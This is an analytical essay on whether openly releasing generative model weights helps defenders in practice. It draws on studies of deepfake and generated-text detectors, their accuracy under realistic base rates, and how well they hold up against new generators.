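# Do openly released generative models speed up defensive tools in practice?

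## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Generative AI models produce text, images, speech, video and computer code. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download. Published models have helped researchers, small companies and hobbyists, but also fraudsters, harassers and hackers. People who favour open release usually respond that those who build protections get the model too, and build them sooner because they can examine its inner workings.

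In the summer of 2026, more than 200 companies and groups, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter that gave a version of that answer. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that where attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*, from Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, also presents open models as a way to narrow the gap between attackers and defenders. Both texts concern software security, but the argument predates them and extends to other fields. Four areas now have enough of a record to test it: the detection of deepfakes (synthetic pictures, video or audio of things that never happened), fraud with cloned voices, watermarking (hidden signals in generated content that software can later recognise), and the finding and fixing of software flaws.

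### Open and closed models

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine the model's output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an app or a programming interface, where the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut people off.

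*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all freely available. Only the most open models resemble open-source software, which anyone can inspect and rebuild in full under a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models are less open than that because Meta publishes the weights under a licence that restricts their use and keeps the training code private.

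With a model's weights, a researcher building a defence can generate fakes by the hundred thousand without asking permission, read the probability the model gave to each word, or retrain the model for another job. An abuser can do the same, including retraining the model to remove the developer's safeguards. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list five distinguishing properties of open models: more people can get access to them, users can customise them more deeply, they run on the user's own hardware, the developer cannot take them back, and the developer cannot see what people do with them.

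Release is irreversible because weights are files, and the developer cannot delete other people's copies. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. The developer of an open model also cannot fix a fault for every user at once, as the provider of a closed model can, and can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

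Restricted models can still leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Even without leaks, other developers catch up. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, puts the gap at a few months. So restriction often delays free access to a capability rather than preventing it, and the delay may give defenders a head start.

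### Grover and GPT-2

The best-known early statement of the argument for releasing generators as a defence dates from 2019. The models involved were tiny by present standards, but people still make the argument in much the same form.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and outlet. Human raters found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it (2.42 on a three-point scale, against 2.19 for the originals). The researchers then trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 real ones and tested them on new articles, half of them fake, so guessing would score 50%. In the abstract, they report 73% accuracy for the best existing detectors and 92% for Grover itself, and they cite the difference as a reason to release strong generators to the public.

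A generator can be good at detecting generated text because of how that text is produced. A language model writes by drawing each next word from a list of candidates with probabilities attached. Grover drew only from the likeliest candidates, which together made up, say, 96% of the probability, whereas human writers also use the unlikely ones. If each word of a human article has a 96% chance of being among the likely candidates, the chance that all *n* words are is 0.96ⁿ, which for 500 words is about one in 700 million. An article with no unlikely words is therefore suspect, and a detector that assigns nearly the same probabilities as the generator is well placed to notice that they are missing. Removing the cut-off didn't make the text much harder to detect, because it then drifted further from human prose the longer it ran.

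The mechanism is real, but the 92-to-73 comparison overstates its effect. The Grover detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), while the largest competing detectors had about 355 million. In the detailed results against the biggest generator, the best competitor reached 70.1%, and a Grover detector of the same size reached 79.5%. About nine points of the 21-point gap therefore came from using Grover, and twelve came from using a bigger model. The detector was also closely related to the generator, because it started from a version saved 100,000 steps earlier in the same training run.

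A less quoted experiment in the same work arguably supports release better. A detector trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the attacker's generator stayed around 50% accurate. Adding thousands of articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. Defenders with few samples of an attacker's output can apparently improve detection substantially by also training on text from a related model.

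The release of Grover, the founding example of defence through open release, was partly restricted. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers explains that the team made the smaller versions public and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that applied for it.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a general text generator, more slowly in the same year. It published the smallest version in February and larger ones in May and August, and held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model until November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) say the delay was meant to give others time to prepare for fake news, impersonation and automated spam. In May, with the two largest models still private, OpenAI published a dataset of outputs from all four sizes so that people could train detectors. This kind of detector is trained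 on samples of a model's output, which a developer can share without releasing the weights.

OpenAI's own detector caught text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. It used RoBERTa, a language model that doesn't generate text, and it beat detectors of equal size made from GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues note that this partly contradicts Grover's result. They accepted that releasing generators has defensive benefits but replied that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". For example, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76% after they retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and having the weights makes that kind of retraining easy. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of abuse so far, so the detector was ready before there was much to detect.

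Later work casts doubt on the idea that the generator makes the best detector. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that small and partly trained models were better detectors across many generators, and that it mattered little whether the detector and generator had been trained on the same data. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the leading closed models matched purpose-built detectors and clearly outperformed open-weight language models at detecting generated text. Public detectors also do poorly on text from newer models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a trial of OpenAI's 2019 detector and three others on scientific text rewritten by 23 newer model versions. When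 set to flag 1% of human abstracts, all four missed most of the rewrites. Grover's result held for one family of models under one sampling method, and it would be rash to assume it applies to images or voices without checking.

### Three claims in one

"Open release speeds up defence" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often offered as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that open access helps defenders build tools. To support it, one need only find tools whose makers used open weights and ask what they would have lost with only samples or a paid interface. Few people dispute it in general. Even *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which is about controlling the risks of open-weight models, lists easier research and outside scrutiny among the main benefits of openness.

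The claim about timing, that defensive tools arrive before the abuse or along with it, is harder to test because it requires comparing when protections became available with when harms occurred. A detector that works well on generators from two years ago supports the claim about tool-building but may count against the one about timing.

The counterfactual claim is that defences arrive sooner than they would have under restricted release. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a given model had stayed closed, so the closest available evidence comes from cases where defenders had a capability privately before the public did, as with GPT-2 in 2019 and several restricted releases in 2026.

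Even if release does bring a defence into use sooner, that doesn't settle whether release was a good idea, because it also brings abuse forward. Suppose that with open weights, abuse takes off in year one and a working defence comes into use in year three, while under restriction, abuse would have taken off in year four and the defence would have come into use in year five. Open weights then bring the defence two years sooner but leave people unprotected for two years instead of one. Evidence about release should therefore cover the gap between abuse taking off and a defence coming into use, which can't be worked out from the defence date alone.

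Kapoor and colleagues start with harm, assessing the marginal risk of an open model, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search or Photoshop. Their method has six steps: identify the threat and who would carry it out, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state the uncertainties. Faster defence belongs to the fifth step, where they cite Grover as an example of a generator that contributes to detection.

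In the first of their two worked cases, automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, partly because they knew of no malicious use of open models for it. That judgement dates from February 2024, and such judgements go out of date quickly. In the second, sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the risk considerable because open models can be tuned to a particular person's likeness, need little skill and run on a phone. They also found that six of the seven misuse studies they checked had omitted or only partly completed some of the six steps. They acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

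Comparing each new model only with the last makes every step look small even as the total keeps growing, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens to boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects more strongly to comparing one open release with the previous one, because nobody can withdraw open weights afterwards. Advocates of openness tend to overlook that if a comparable model is already free to download, a new release adds little for defenders as well as attackers. Harms and benefits must be measured against the same baseline.

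Timing should also be judged by when a defence comes into use, because publication dates will usually make defence look quicker than it was. A detector described in a paper protects nobody until someone maintains it, a bank or platform installs it, and staff act on its alarms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that researchers had new tools for marking and identifying AI-generated content but that implementation remained inconsistent. Saxe, who argues for wide access, also emphasises who adopts a capability, how they adopt it and how fast. He expects defenders to do well at adoption because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack.

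### What a detector's numbers mean

Much of the evidence comes as accuracy figures for detectors, which are easy to misread. A detector gives each item a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold its operator picks. Recall is the share of fakes that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of real items that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither is much use without the other. Researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC sums up performance over all possible thresholds, which is useful for ranking detectors, but it doesn't show how well a detector works at the one threshold a bank or social network has to pick.

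None of these figures depends on the base rate, the share of all checked items that are in fact fake. The usefulness of an alarm depends on it heavily. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of alarms that are right, where π is the base rate:

share of alarms that are right = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Take a million items of which 1,000 are fake, and a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items. It raises 950 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 real items, which makes 49,950 false alarms. Under 2% of its alarms are right. The same detector looks completely different at other base rates:

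| Fakes per million items | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 50,000 | 0.002% |

The top row is how laboratories often test. The bottom row is plausible, since *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), which accompanied a large public contest, suggests that deepfakes may make up less than one in a million videos in the real world. Some test sets, by contrast, contain mostly fakes. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79% of the images are fake, so a program that labels everything fake would score 79% accuracy, a problem the paper acknowledges.

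The base rate of fakes can even reverse how detectors rank. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of several image detectors had a false positive rate more than nine times that of one single detector. If 1% of images were fake, about 57% of the single detector's alarms would be right, compared with 13% of the combination's. Stefan Axelsson described the same problem for computer intrusion alarms in 2000, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts. It also explains why OpenAI said in August 2019 that a deployed text detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, when the best methods reached the low to mid 90s.

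An operator can address this by lowering the false positive rate or by checking fewer things. If the rate were 0.1% instead of 5%, the detector in the example would raise 999 false alarms and 950 true ones, so about half of its alarms would be right. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends checking at high-value decisions, where fakes are likely to be more common and a false alarm does little harm compared with the possible loss, as with a callback before a large bank transfer. A detector may be adequate there even if it would be useless for filtering a whole platform.

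## How do open generators help people build deepfake detectors?

Most detectors of fake pictures and video are classifiers that learn from labelled examples, so building one requires many fakes. Someone with a generator's weights can produce these fakes, limited mainly by computing time. The weights also make it easier to produce fakes that closely match real pictures, so a detector trained on them has fewer irrelevant differences to rely on. A second approach uses the weights to check how accurately the generator can redraw a suspect picture.

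### Making fakes in bulk

In 2020 Wang and colleagues trained a detector on images from a single generator, ProGAN, and showed that it could recognise images from several others. GenImage, a dataset from 2023, contains about 1.4 million fakes from eight generators, of which only Midjourney was closed. For *Community Forensics* (2024), Park and Owens downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face, starting with the most popular, and made about 400 images with each. Almost all were latent diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step from a compressed version of it, and a large fraction were adaptations of Stable Diffusion. Park and Owens then added 19 generators picked by hand for variety, and paired the resulting 2.7 million fakes with as many real images.

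Their best detector classified 89% of images correctly in a test on 21 generators that were not in its training data, 11 of them from commercial developers. A detector trained on GenImage scored 82%, and the ProGAN detector from 2020 scored 51%, barely better than chance.

Those detectors differ in design as well as training data, so another experiment is more informative. Park and Owens trained detectors on 100,000 images drawn from between 3 and 3,333 generators. Using more generators improved detection, even of images from types of generator missing from the training set, but the gains flattened out beyond about 1,000 generators. A detector trained on the 19 hand-picked generators also did about as well on commercial images as one trained on the 4,763 downloaded generators, with fewer than half as many training images. Training on both sets worked better still. So a defender gains little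 from another variant of Stable Diffusion and a good deal more from a generator that works differently.

Park and Owens point out that the thousands of open models online have also made detection harder, since even a small change in how a generator resizes or compresses its training images can cause a detector to make errors. If Stable Diffusion had stayed closed, defenders wouldn't have had most of those 4,763 generators for training, but they also wouldn't have needed to recognise those models' output. Park and Owens don't recommend using their data to train detectors for direct real-world use, because the error rates are still too high for many critical applications.

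Defenders can buy the output of closed generators, but they get less of it and face restrictions. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,000 clips from each of 20 open video generators, but only 2,000 from each of 11 it classed as closed, because of its budget. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used three open generators to make 1,626 clips of people speaking in public, which took about 440 hours of processing on high-end chips. It also includes clips bought from four commercial generators through a platform called Higgsfield, whose terms forbid using them to train a detector, so they can only be used for testing. It leaves out commercial fakes of official statements to comply with the platform's rules. Despite these obstacles, some closed output can be used for training, as GenImage did with Midjourney images.

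Defenders may not need many fakes to train a detector. Shykula and colleagues took GenD-PE, the best of the nine detectors they tested, which was originally trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They retrained it on official-statement videos, with just 71 fakes, all from the open generator HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on other kinds of scene. On four closed generators, its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 for xAI's Grok Imagine, from 0.77 to 0.96 for Google's Veo 3.1 and from 0.88 to 0.93 for Alibaba's Wan 2.6, but fell from 0.71 to 0.70 for Kling 3.0.

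That is an impressive improvement from 71 clips, but a defender could easily buy that many, or a developer could hand them out, as OpenAI did with GPT-2's text. The choice of generator also mattered a great deal. When Shykula and colleagues trained on clips from the open Wan 2.2 instead, the average across all generators hardly moved, and with LTX 2.3 it fell. It seems hard to predict which of the three would help, which is a reason to want several generators to experiment with.

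### Redrawing the suspect picture

A latent diffusion model includes an encoder, E, which compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, and a decoder, D, which turns the grid back into a picture. A defender can pass a suspect picture x through both and measure the distance between x and the result, D(E(x)). If the picture came from that decoder, it should come back almost unchanged. A real photograph contains details that the decoder can't quite reproduce, so it changes more.

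AEROBLADE, a detector that needs no training, applies simple statistics to the reconstruction error, which is the difference between a picture and a model's reconstruction of it. The earlier detector DIRE adds noise to the picture, has a diffusion model remove it, and trains a classifier on the resulting error.

Both methods need the weights because the defender has to feed in their own picture and get back a plain reconstruction. A service that turns text prompts into finished images doesn't allow this. Even a service that edits uploaded pictures returns a new picture instead of a reconstruction, and may resize, compress or watermark it in ways the customer can't switch off. A defender facing a closed generator can still use an open model as a stand-in, but the result then depends on the two models producing images in similar ways.

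The method has a weakness that gets worse with time, as Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*. They write the reconstruction of a picture x as

R(x) = Π(x) + δ(x)

where Π(x) is the closest picture to x that the generator could have made, and δ(x) is random error from the process of reconstruction. A fake from that generator is already something the generator could make, so Π(x) = x and the total error is just |δ(x)|. For a real photograph the error is |x − Π(x) − δ(x)|. The useful part is x − Π(x), the gap between the photograph and the nearest thing the generator can draw. Better generators can draw something closer to any given photograph, so the gap shrinks until the random error hides it.

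Qi and colleagues reconstruct the picture, reconstruct the reconstruction, and subtract the second error from the first. Suppose the random error varies between 5 and 15 units from picture to picture, and the gap for real photographs is 2 units. A single reconstruction is then nearly useless, because an error of 9 could come from either kind of picture. But if the random error is about the same in both reconstructions, subtracting cancels it, leaving a difference of about 0 for a fake and about 2 units for a photograph. Qi and colleagues report improvements of around 20% to 30% over the strongest competing detector. The method depends on the two random errors being similar, and the defender still needs a model to run.

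Reconstruction-based detectors also need fresh examples. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.43 million images, including fakes from 42 recent generators, and tested DIRE on them. As published, DIRE had an AUC of 0.40 on their validation images, which is worse than guessing. After retraining on fakes from 19 open generators, it reached 0.98 on the same images and 0.80 when they were blurred, compressed or otherwise altered. The test was somewhat harder for this type of method because the dataset's filters had discarded images that an encoder and decoder reproduced unusually well. Even so, most of DIRE's success on this dataset came from new training data.

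### Matching real and fake

A classifier will use any difference between the real and fake examples in its training set. If the real pictures are mostly holiday photos and the fakes are mostly dragons, it can score well by recognising dragons. Differences in file format cause the same problem, so Ma and colleagues converted all their videos, real and fake, to a single format.

The usual solution is to make each fake resemble a particular real picture. Gushchin and colleagues had one AI model describe a real photograph in detail and another condense the description into a prompt of about 35 to 50 words, which they gave to three or four generators. They applied the same limits on properties such as brightness and complexity to real and generated images. They also kept each photograph and all its imitations together in either the training set or a test set, so that detectors weren't tested on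 near-copies of pictures they had trained on. Shykula and colleagues similarly wrote prompts from frames of real videos, and also used the open generators to make clips that began from the real video's first frame.

None of this strictly requires weights, and both teams also used their prompts on closed generators. Researchers do need the weights to make the closest match, which pairs a photograph x with its own reconstruction, D(E(x)), produced by running the photograph through the generator's encoder and then its decoder. Both images show the same scene in the same light, so almost the only difference a detector can learn is the traces the decoder leaves.

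It is less clear how much the matching helps. B-Free, a 2025 detector whose makers call its training bias-free, did best of the seven ready-made detectors that Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) tested in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. Its AUC averaged 0.93 across 14 generators, compared with 0.86 for the runner-up. But when they retrained B-Free on a different dataset, it still scored 0.91, while two rivals retrained on the same data scored 0.88 and 0.83. Much of its lead must come from something other than its original training data. Park and Owens also compared matched with unmatched real images and found only marginal differences. They suggest that strict matching matters less when the dataset is large enough. Matching probably helps most when examples are few.

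The most useful open model for building a detector may be one that analyzes images rather than generating them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues built their detector on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that turns images into numerical descriptions. They compared eight vision models as the basis for a detector, keeping each one's weights fixed and training only a small classifier on top. DINOv3 averaged an AUC of 0.99 on five unseen generators. CLIP, an older model trained on captioned pictures and often used in detectors, averaged 0.88, and MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, averaged 0.85. OpenAI got a similar result with text in 2019, when its detector based on RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, beat those based on GPT-2. These results show that open weights help people build detectors, but they don't support releasing image generators.

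### Are open generators easier to catch?

If access to the weights helps defenders, we might expect detectors to do better on open generators than on closed ones. No one has run a clean experiment on this, but several teams have tested the same detectors on both. The table shows average AUCs.

| Test | Detector | What it had trained on | Open generators | Closed generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
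| Shykula and colleagues, video | DFD-FCG | 2019 face manipulations | 0.574 | 0.345 |
| | PwTF-DVD | 2019 face manipulations | 0.705 | 0.483 |
| | GenD-PE | 2019 face manipulations | 0.709 | 0.756 |
| Ma and colleagues, video | CNNSpot | One open generator | 0.856 | 0.706 |
| | Effort | One open generator | 0.875 | 0.941 |
| Gushchin and colleagues, hardest images | Average of retrained detectors | 19 open generators | 0.754 | 0.744 |

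As expected, most of the video detectors tested did worse on closed generators than on open ones: 19 of the 22 for which Ma and colleagues give an AUC, and eight of the nine that Shykula and colleagues tested. However, crediting open weights for this difference would be a mistake.

None of the nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested had trained on output from any of the generators in the test, open or closed, so they had no advantage on the open ones. Several scored below 0.5 on the commercial clips, meaning that they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos, and comparisons between scores that poor don't mean much. GenD-PE, the best of the nine, did slightly better on the commercial clips than on the open ones. Student volunteers who watched muted five-second clips also did better on the commercial fakes, spotting about 65% of them, compared with 47% of those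 that the open generators had made from text prompts. Shykula and colleagues describe their comparison of open and closed generators as diagnostic rather than causal, which seems right.

Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on Open-Sora, an open generator, so openness could have helped them. But their open test clips all came from the same balanced collection of prompts as the training clips, while the closed ones came from official demonstrations, users' posts and other sources, with no restriction on subject or resolution. The closed clips therefore differed from the training clips in material as well as in generator. The sorting into open and closed is also loose, since the closed group includes an earlier version of Open-Sora, as well as CausVid, which was still closed when they collected the clips.

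Alibaba's Wan allows a fairer comparison, because both teams tested detectors on an open and a closed version of it. Ma and colleagues found that 17 of the 22 detectors did better on the closed version, though a few only slightly. Shykula and colleagues found that seven of nine did better on the closed Wan 2.6 than on text-prompted clips from the open Wan 2.2, even though Wan 2.6 is newer and viewers rate its output higher. These results cover only one family of models, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if openness made a generator's output easier to detect.

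Gushchin and colleagues controlled the content of their images much more carefully, and found almost no difference between detection of open and closed generators, with an average AUC of 0.754 for seven open generators and 0.744 for nine closed ones. Seven of the closed generators date from 2026 and none of the open ones do, which should make the closed group harder to detect. But the team chose the open generators for this set partly because they were hard to detect, while including every closed generator they had, which could hide a gap among generators in general. The gap was wider at the usual threshold of 0.5, where the detectors caught 48% of the open fakes and 42% of the closed ones.

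Training on a particular generator didn't reliably help detectors catch it. In the validation set, the average AUC was 0.864 for generators the detectors had trained on and 0.870 for those they hadn't. In the main test set, it was 0.865 and 0.853. The generators in each group differ in difficulty, so these averages could obscure a modest benefit. Still, the result weakens the argument that a new generator should be released because defenders need that specific one.

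A generator's age seems to affect detection more than its openness does. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' results, 10 of 12 detectors did better on Midjourney v5, a closed generator from 2023, than on Stable Diffusion 3, an open one from 2024. The performance of three older detectors also dropped steeply within the open Stable Diffusion family. SPAI, for example, had an AUC of 0.93 on version 2 and 0.94 on the later SDXL, but 0.61 on version 3. The closed Midjourney v6.1 and the open Flux came out within days of each other in the summer of 2024, and six detectors did better on Midjourney while six did better on Flux.

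Output quality is a weak explanation for the rest because it is a poor guide to how detectable a generator is, although Ma and colleagues found that closed generators made somewhat better videos on average. When Gushchin and colleagues had three automated judges rank open generators' images, HiDream-I1-Full won the most comparisons, yet detectors caught its images fairly easily. Kandinsky 5, the hardest to catch, ranked fourth of the seven open generators in their hardest set.

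Processing is harder to rule out, because a closed developer may sharpen or compress a picture before the customer sees it, and outsiders can't tell. This could make a closed generator look harder to detect even if the underlying model were no better at avoiding telltale traces. When Gushchin and colleagues applied chains of such alterations to the open generators' images, the average AUC across detectors fell from 0.79 to 0.60.

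Open weights are useful to defenders even if the gap between open and closed generators is small, because what a detector learns from open generators carries over to closed ones. Gushchin and colleagues retrained their detectors entirely on open generators, and they did about as well on the nine closed generators as on the seven hard open ones. Retraining also made a large difference. On altered images from those seven, the best conventional detector had an AUC of 0.55 as published, and the best retrained one had 0.75. None of the teams trained a comparison detector on the same number of purchased images, so it's uncertain how much of such gains depends on having the weights rather than recent examples from any source. Given how much 71 clips improved GenD-PE, purchased examples would probably help a lot.

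## Do deepfake detectors keep up with new generators?

A detector trained on last year's fakes usually does worse on this year's. Estimates of the loss range from a few hundredths of AUC to complete failure, largely because researchers define "new generator" very differently.

### How far performance falls

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute compared two versions of DeepSpeak, a dataset of real and faked videos of people talking in front of webcams. The first version came out in August 2024, and the fakes in the second date from April 2025. Richings and colleagues treat the gap as about six months of progress. Each version shows roughly 200 people, and the two don't share any of the exact same deepfake tools. The detector processes individual frames with a standard image network, then passes the results to a second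 network that takes their order into account.

When trained and tested on videos from the same version, the detector had an AUC of 0.997 on the older version and 0.998 on the newer. When it was trained on the older version and tested on the newer, its AUC fell to 0.902 and its recall fell from 98.7% to 64.2%, so it missed more than a third of the newer fakes.

Six months of progress in generators explains only part of the drop between the two datasets, which also differ in other ways. About half the fakes in the newer test set are avatar videos, which animate a single still picture, and the older version contains none. Some of the newer version's face swaps came from SimSwap, a tool published in 2020. The real videos differ too. The detector trained on the newer version wrongly flagged 0.3% of real videos in its own test set but 24% of those in the older one, and better generators can't explain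 mistakes about real videos.

Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, got a much bleaker result. They fed four small detectors, light enough for a phone, a simulated stream of six datasets in order of release from 2018 to 2024, and tried eight ways of updating the detectors as they went. In more than 600 runs, the average AUC on datasets still to come stayed close to 0.5. The best score on the next dataset in line was 0.594, or 0.094 better than guessing, and on average 54% of any such advantage survived each further step. From these two numbers they calculated what the best strategy would achieve three steps ahead:

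0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54³ ≈ 0.515

This is an extrapolation, and the detectors were already close to chance at the first step. A step is also only a move to another dataset, which could span months or years. Fontana and colleagues conclude that every generator leaves a unique signature, so training on old ones can't prepare a detector for new ones. Their data don't fit that explanation well. The last two datasets both contain pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the final step introduced no new generator, yet no run scored above 0.594 there either. The datasets range from small face-swap videos to fully synthetic pictures, and this change of material probably caused much of the poor performance.

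AI-GenBench, a benchmark of 36 image generators released between 2017 and 2024, is a better test of how detectors perform as new generators appear. It sorts the generators by release date into groups of four, each covering about ten months on average. A detector is trained on the earlier groups and tested on the next, which is then added to the training data. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) used the benchmark to compare training methods. With standard settings, a detector built on Meta's vision model DINOv2 had an average AUC of 0.993 on generators it had trained on and 0.946 on the next four. Longer training and repeated JPEG compression, which imitates what social networks do to pictures, raised the AUC on the next four to 0.974.

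A smaller model, ResNet-50, scored only 0.920 and 0.851 with the standard settings. So a detector that is one group behind loses some performance, but a good one still does much better than guessing. The benchmark covers wholly synthetic pictures, and Pellegrini and colleagues caution that it doesn't test edits to part of a real photograph.

### New kinds of fake and new dates

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested a detector trained only on face swaps against 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. Newer generators were somewhat harder to detect, but the correlation between release year and AUC was only −0.30, which could easily be chance with so few generators. The kind of fake mattered far more, as averages of the individual results show:

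| Kind of fake | Generators | Years | Average AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 6 | 2016–2023 | 0.91 | 0.82–0.95 |
| Reenactment (changing a face's movements) | 6 | 2019–2023 | 0.64 | 0.43–0.82 |
| Wholly synthetic face | 9 | 2020–2024 | 0.63 | 0.43–0.77 |

The detector did better on FaceDancer, a face-swap tool from 2023, than on the oldest face-swap tool in the set. It scored below 0.5 on Wav2Lip, a lip-sync tool from 2019.

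Biswas also reports that a generator's release date has no independent effect on calibration error, the mismatch between the probabilities a detector gives and how often items with those probabilities turn out to be fake. The correlation between this error and release year fell from 0.30 to 0.01 after Biswas controlled for the detector's AUC on each generator. But we would expect a better generator to do harm by lowering AUC, so controlling for AUC removes much of the effect we want to measure. The result means that an old generator the detector can't handle is as troublesome as a new one, not that detectors keep up with new generators.

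Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, ran roughly the opposite experiment for their benchmark, AIGIBench. They trained 11 detectors on synthetic pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. All 11 caught at least 94% of new ProGAN pictures. Ten caught less than 7% of face swaps made with a tool called BlendFace, and five of those caught none. The face-swap detector that Biswas tested had an AUC of 0.94 on BlendFace, so its fakes aren't especially hard to detect for a detector trained on fakes of that kind.

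A detector's design can matter as much as its training data. The 11 detectors all trained on the same pictures, but they caught between 2% and 99% of the fakes from R3GAN, a newer generator of the same broad type as ProGAN.

These results make it hard to give one figure for how long a detector stays effective. It may handle several years of new face-swap tools and then fail on the first convincing avatar tool. This agrees with Park and Owens's findings on the value of varied generators.

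### Moving the threshold

In the Turing study, recall fell much further than AUC. That happens when new fakes still tend to score above real videos, but no longer above the threshold. Suppose real videos score around 0.1, old fakes score around 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. If new fakes score around 0.4, they still rank above real videos, but the detector misses nearly all of them unless the operator lowers the threshold to, say, 0.25.

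Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, tested this repair on nine published image detectors. They left each detector unchanged and shifted all its scores by one constant, which they chose using 100 images from the test data. Average accuracy rose by between 1.6 and 10.1 points on a benchmark of 16 generators, and by between 4.9 and 16.2 points on GenImage. The largest gain was on GenImage, where the accuracy of a detector called RINE rose from 81.8% to 97.9%. On images from one generator, GLIDE, its accuracy rose from 53% to 97%. A badly placed threshold therefore caused much of the detectors' apparent failure to recognise new fakes.

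The repair can't help much when a detector no longer scores fake pictures higher than real ones. CNNSpot, a detector from 2020, improved only from 50% to 54% on pictures from a generator called ADM. Lowering the threshold also flags more real pictures, which is a problem on a platform where few uploads are fake. Yang and colleagues also offer a version that needs no labels, and it worked almost as well for RINE. But this version looks for a dividing line between two clusters of scores, and a stream of uploads with very few fakes may have no visible second cluster.

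Even the labelled version needs only 100 images, including the real ones. A defender can buy them, as with the 71 clips that improved GenD-PE.

Operators may be able to tell when a detector needs repair without labelling new data. Biswas calibrated a detector on familiar face-swap tools and applied that calibration to the other generators. The average uncertainty of the detector's scores on a batch of items distinguished the generators where its probabilities had become unreliable from the rest, with an AUC of 0.99. The link between uncertainty and poor detection was much weaker on one of the two other detectors tested, so operators would have to check it on their own systems.

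### The cost of retraining

Where the ranking itself has failed, the detector needs new examples, but updating it can take little computing. In simulations by Fontana and colleagues, all the updates to the best of the small detectors over 80 simulated months took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. It ended with an AUC of 0.932. Training the same model on all six datasets at once took about 74 hours and gave an AUC of 0.960.

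Pellegrini and colleagues found a similar trade-off with bigger models. When new generators appeared, they trained the detectors on the new pictures and a shrinking sample of pictures from old generators. This took 43% as much training on average as retraining on everything, and lowered the AUC on the next group of generators by about 0.9 points. Training on the new pictures alone took even less, but made the detectors noticeably worse at recognising old fakes.

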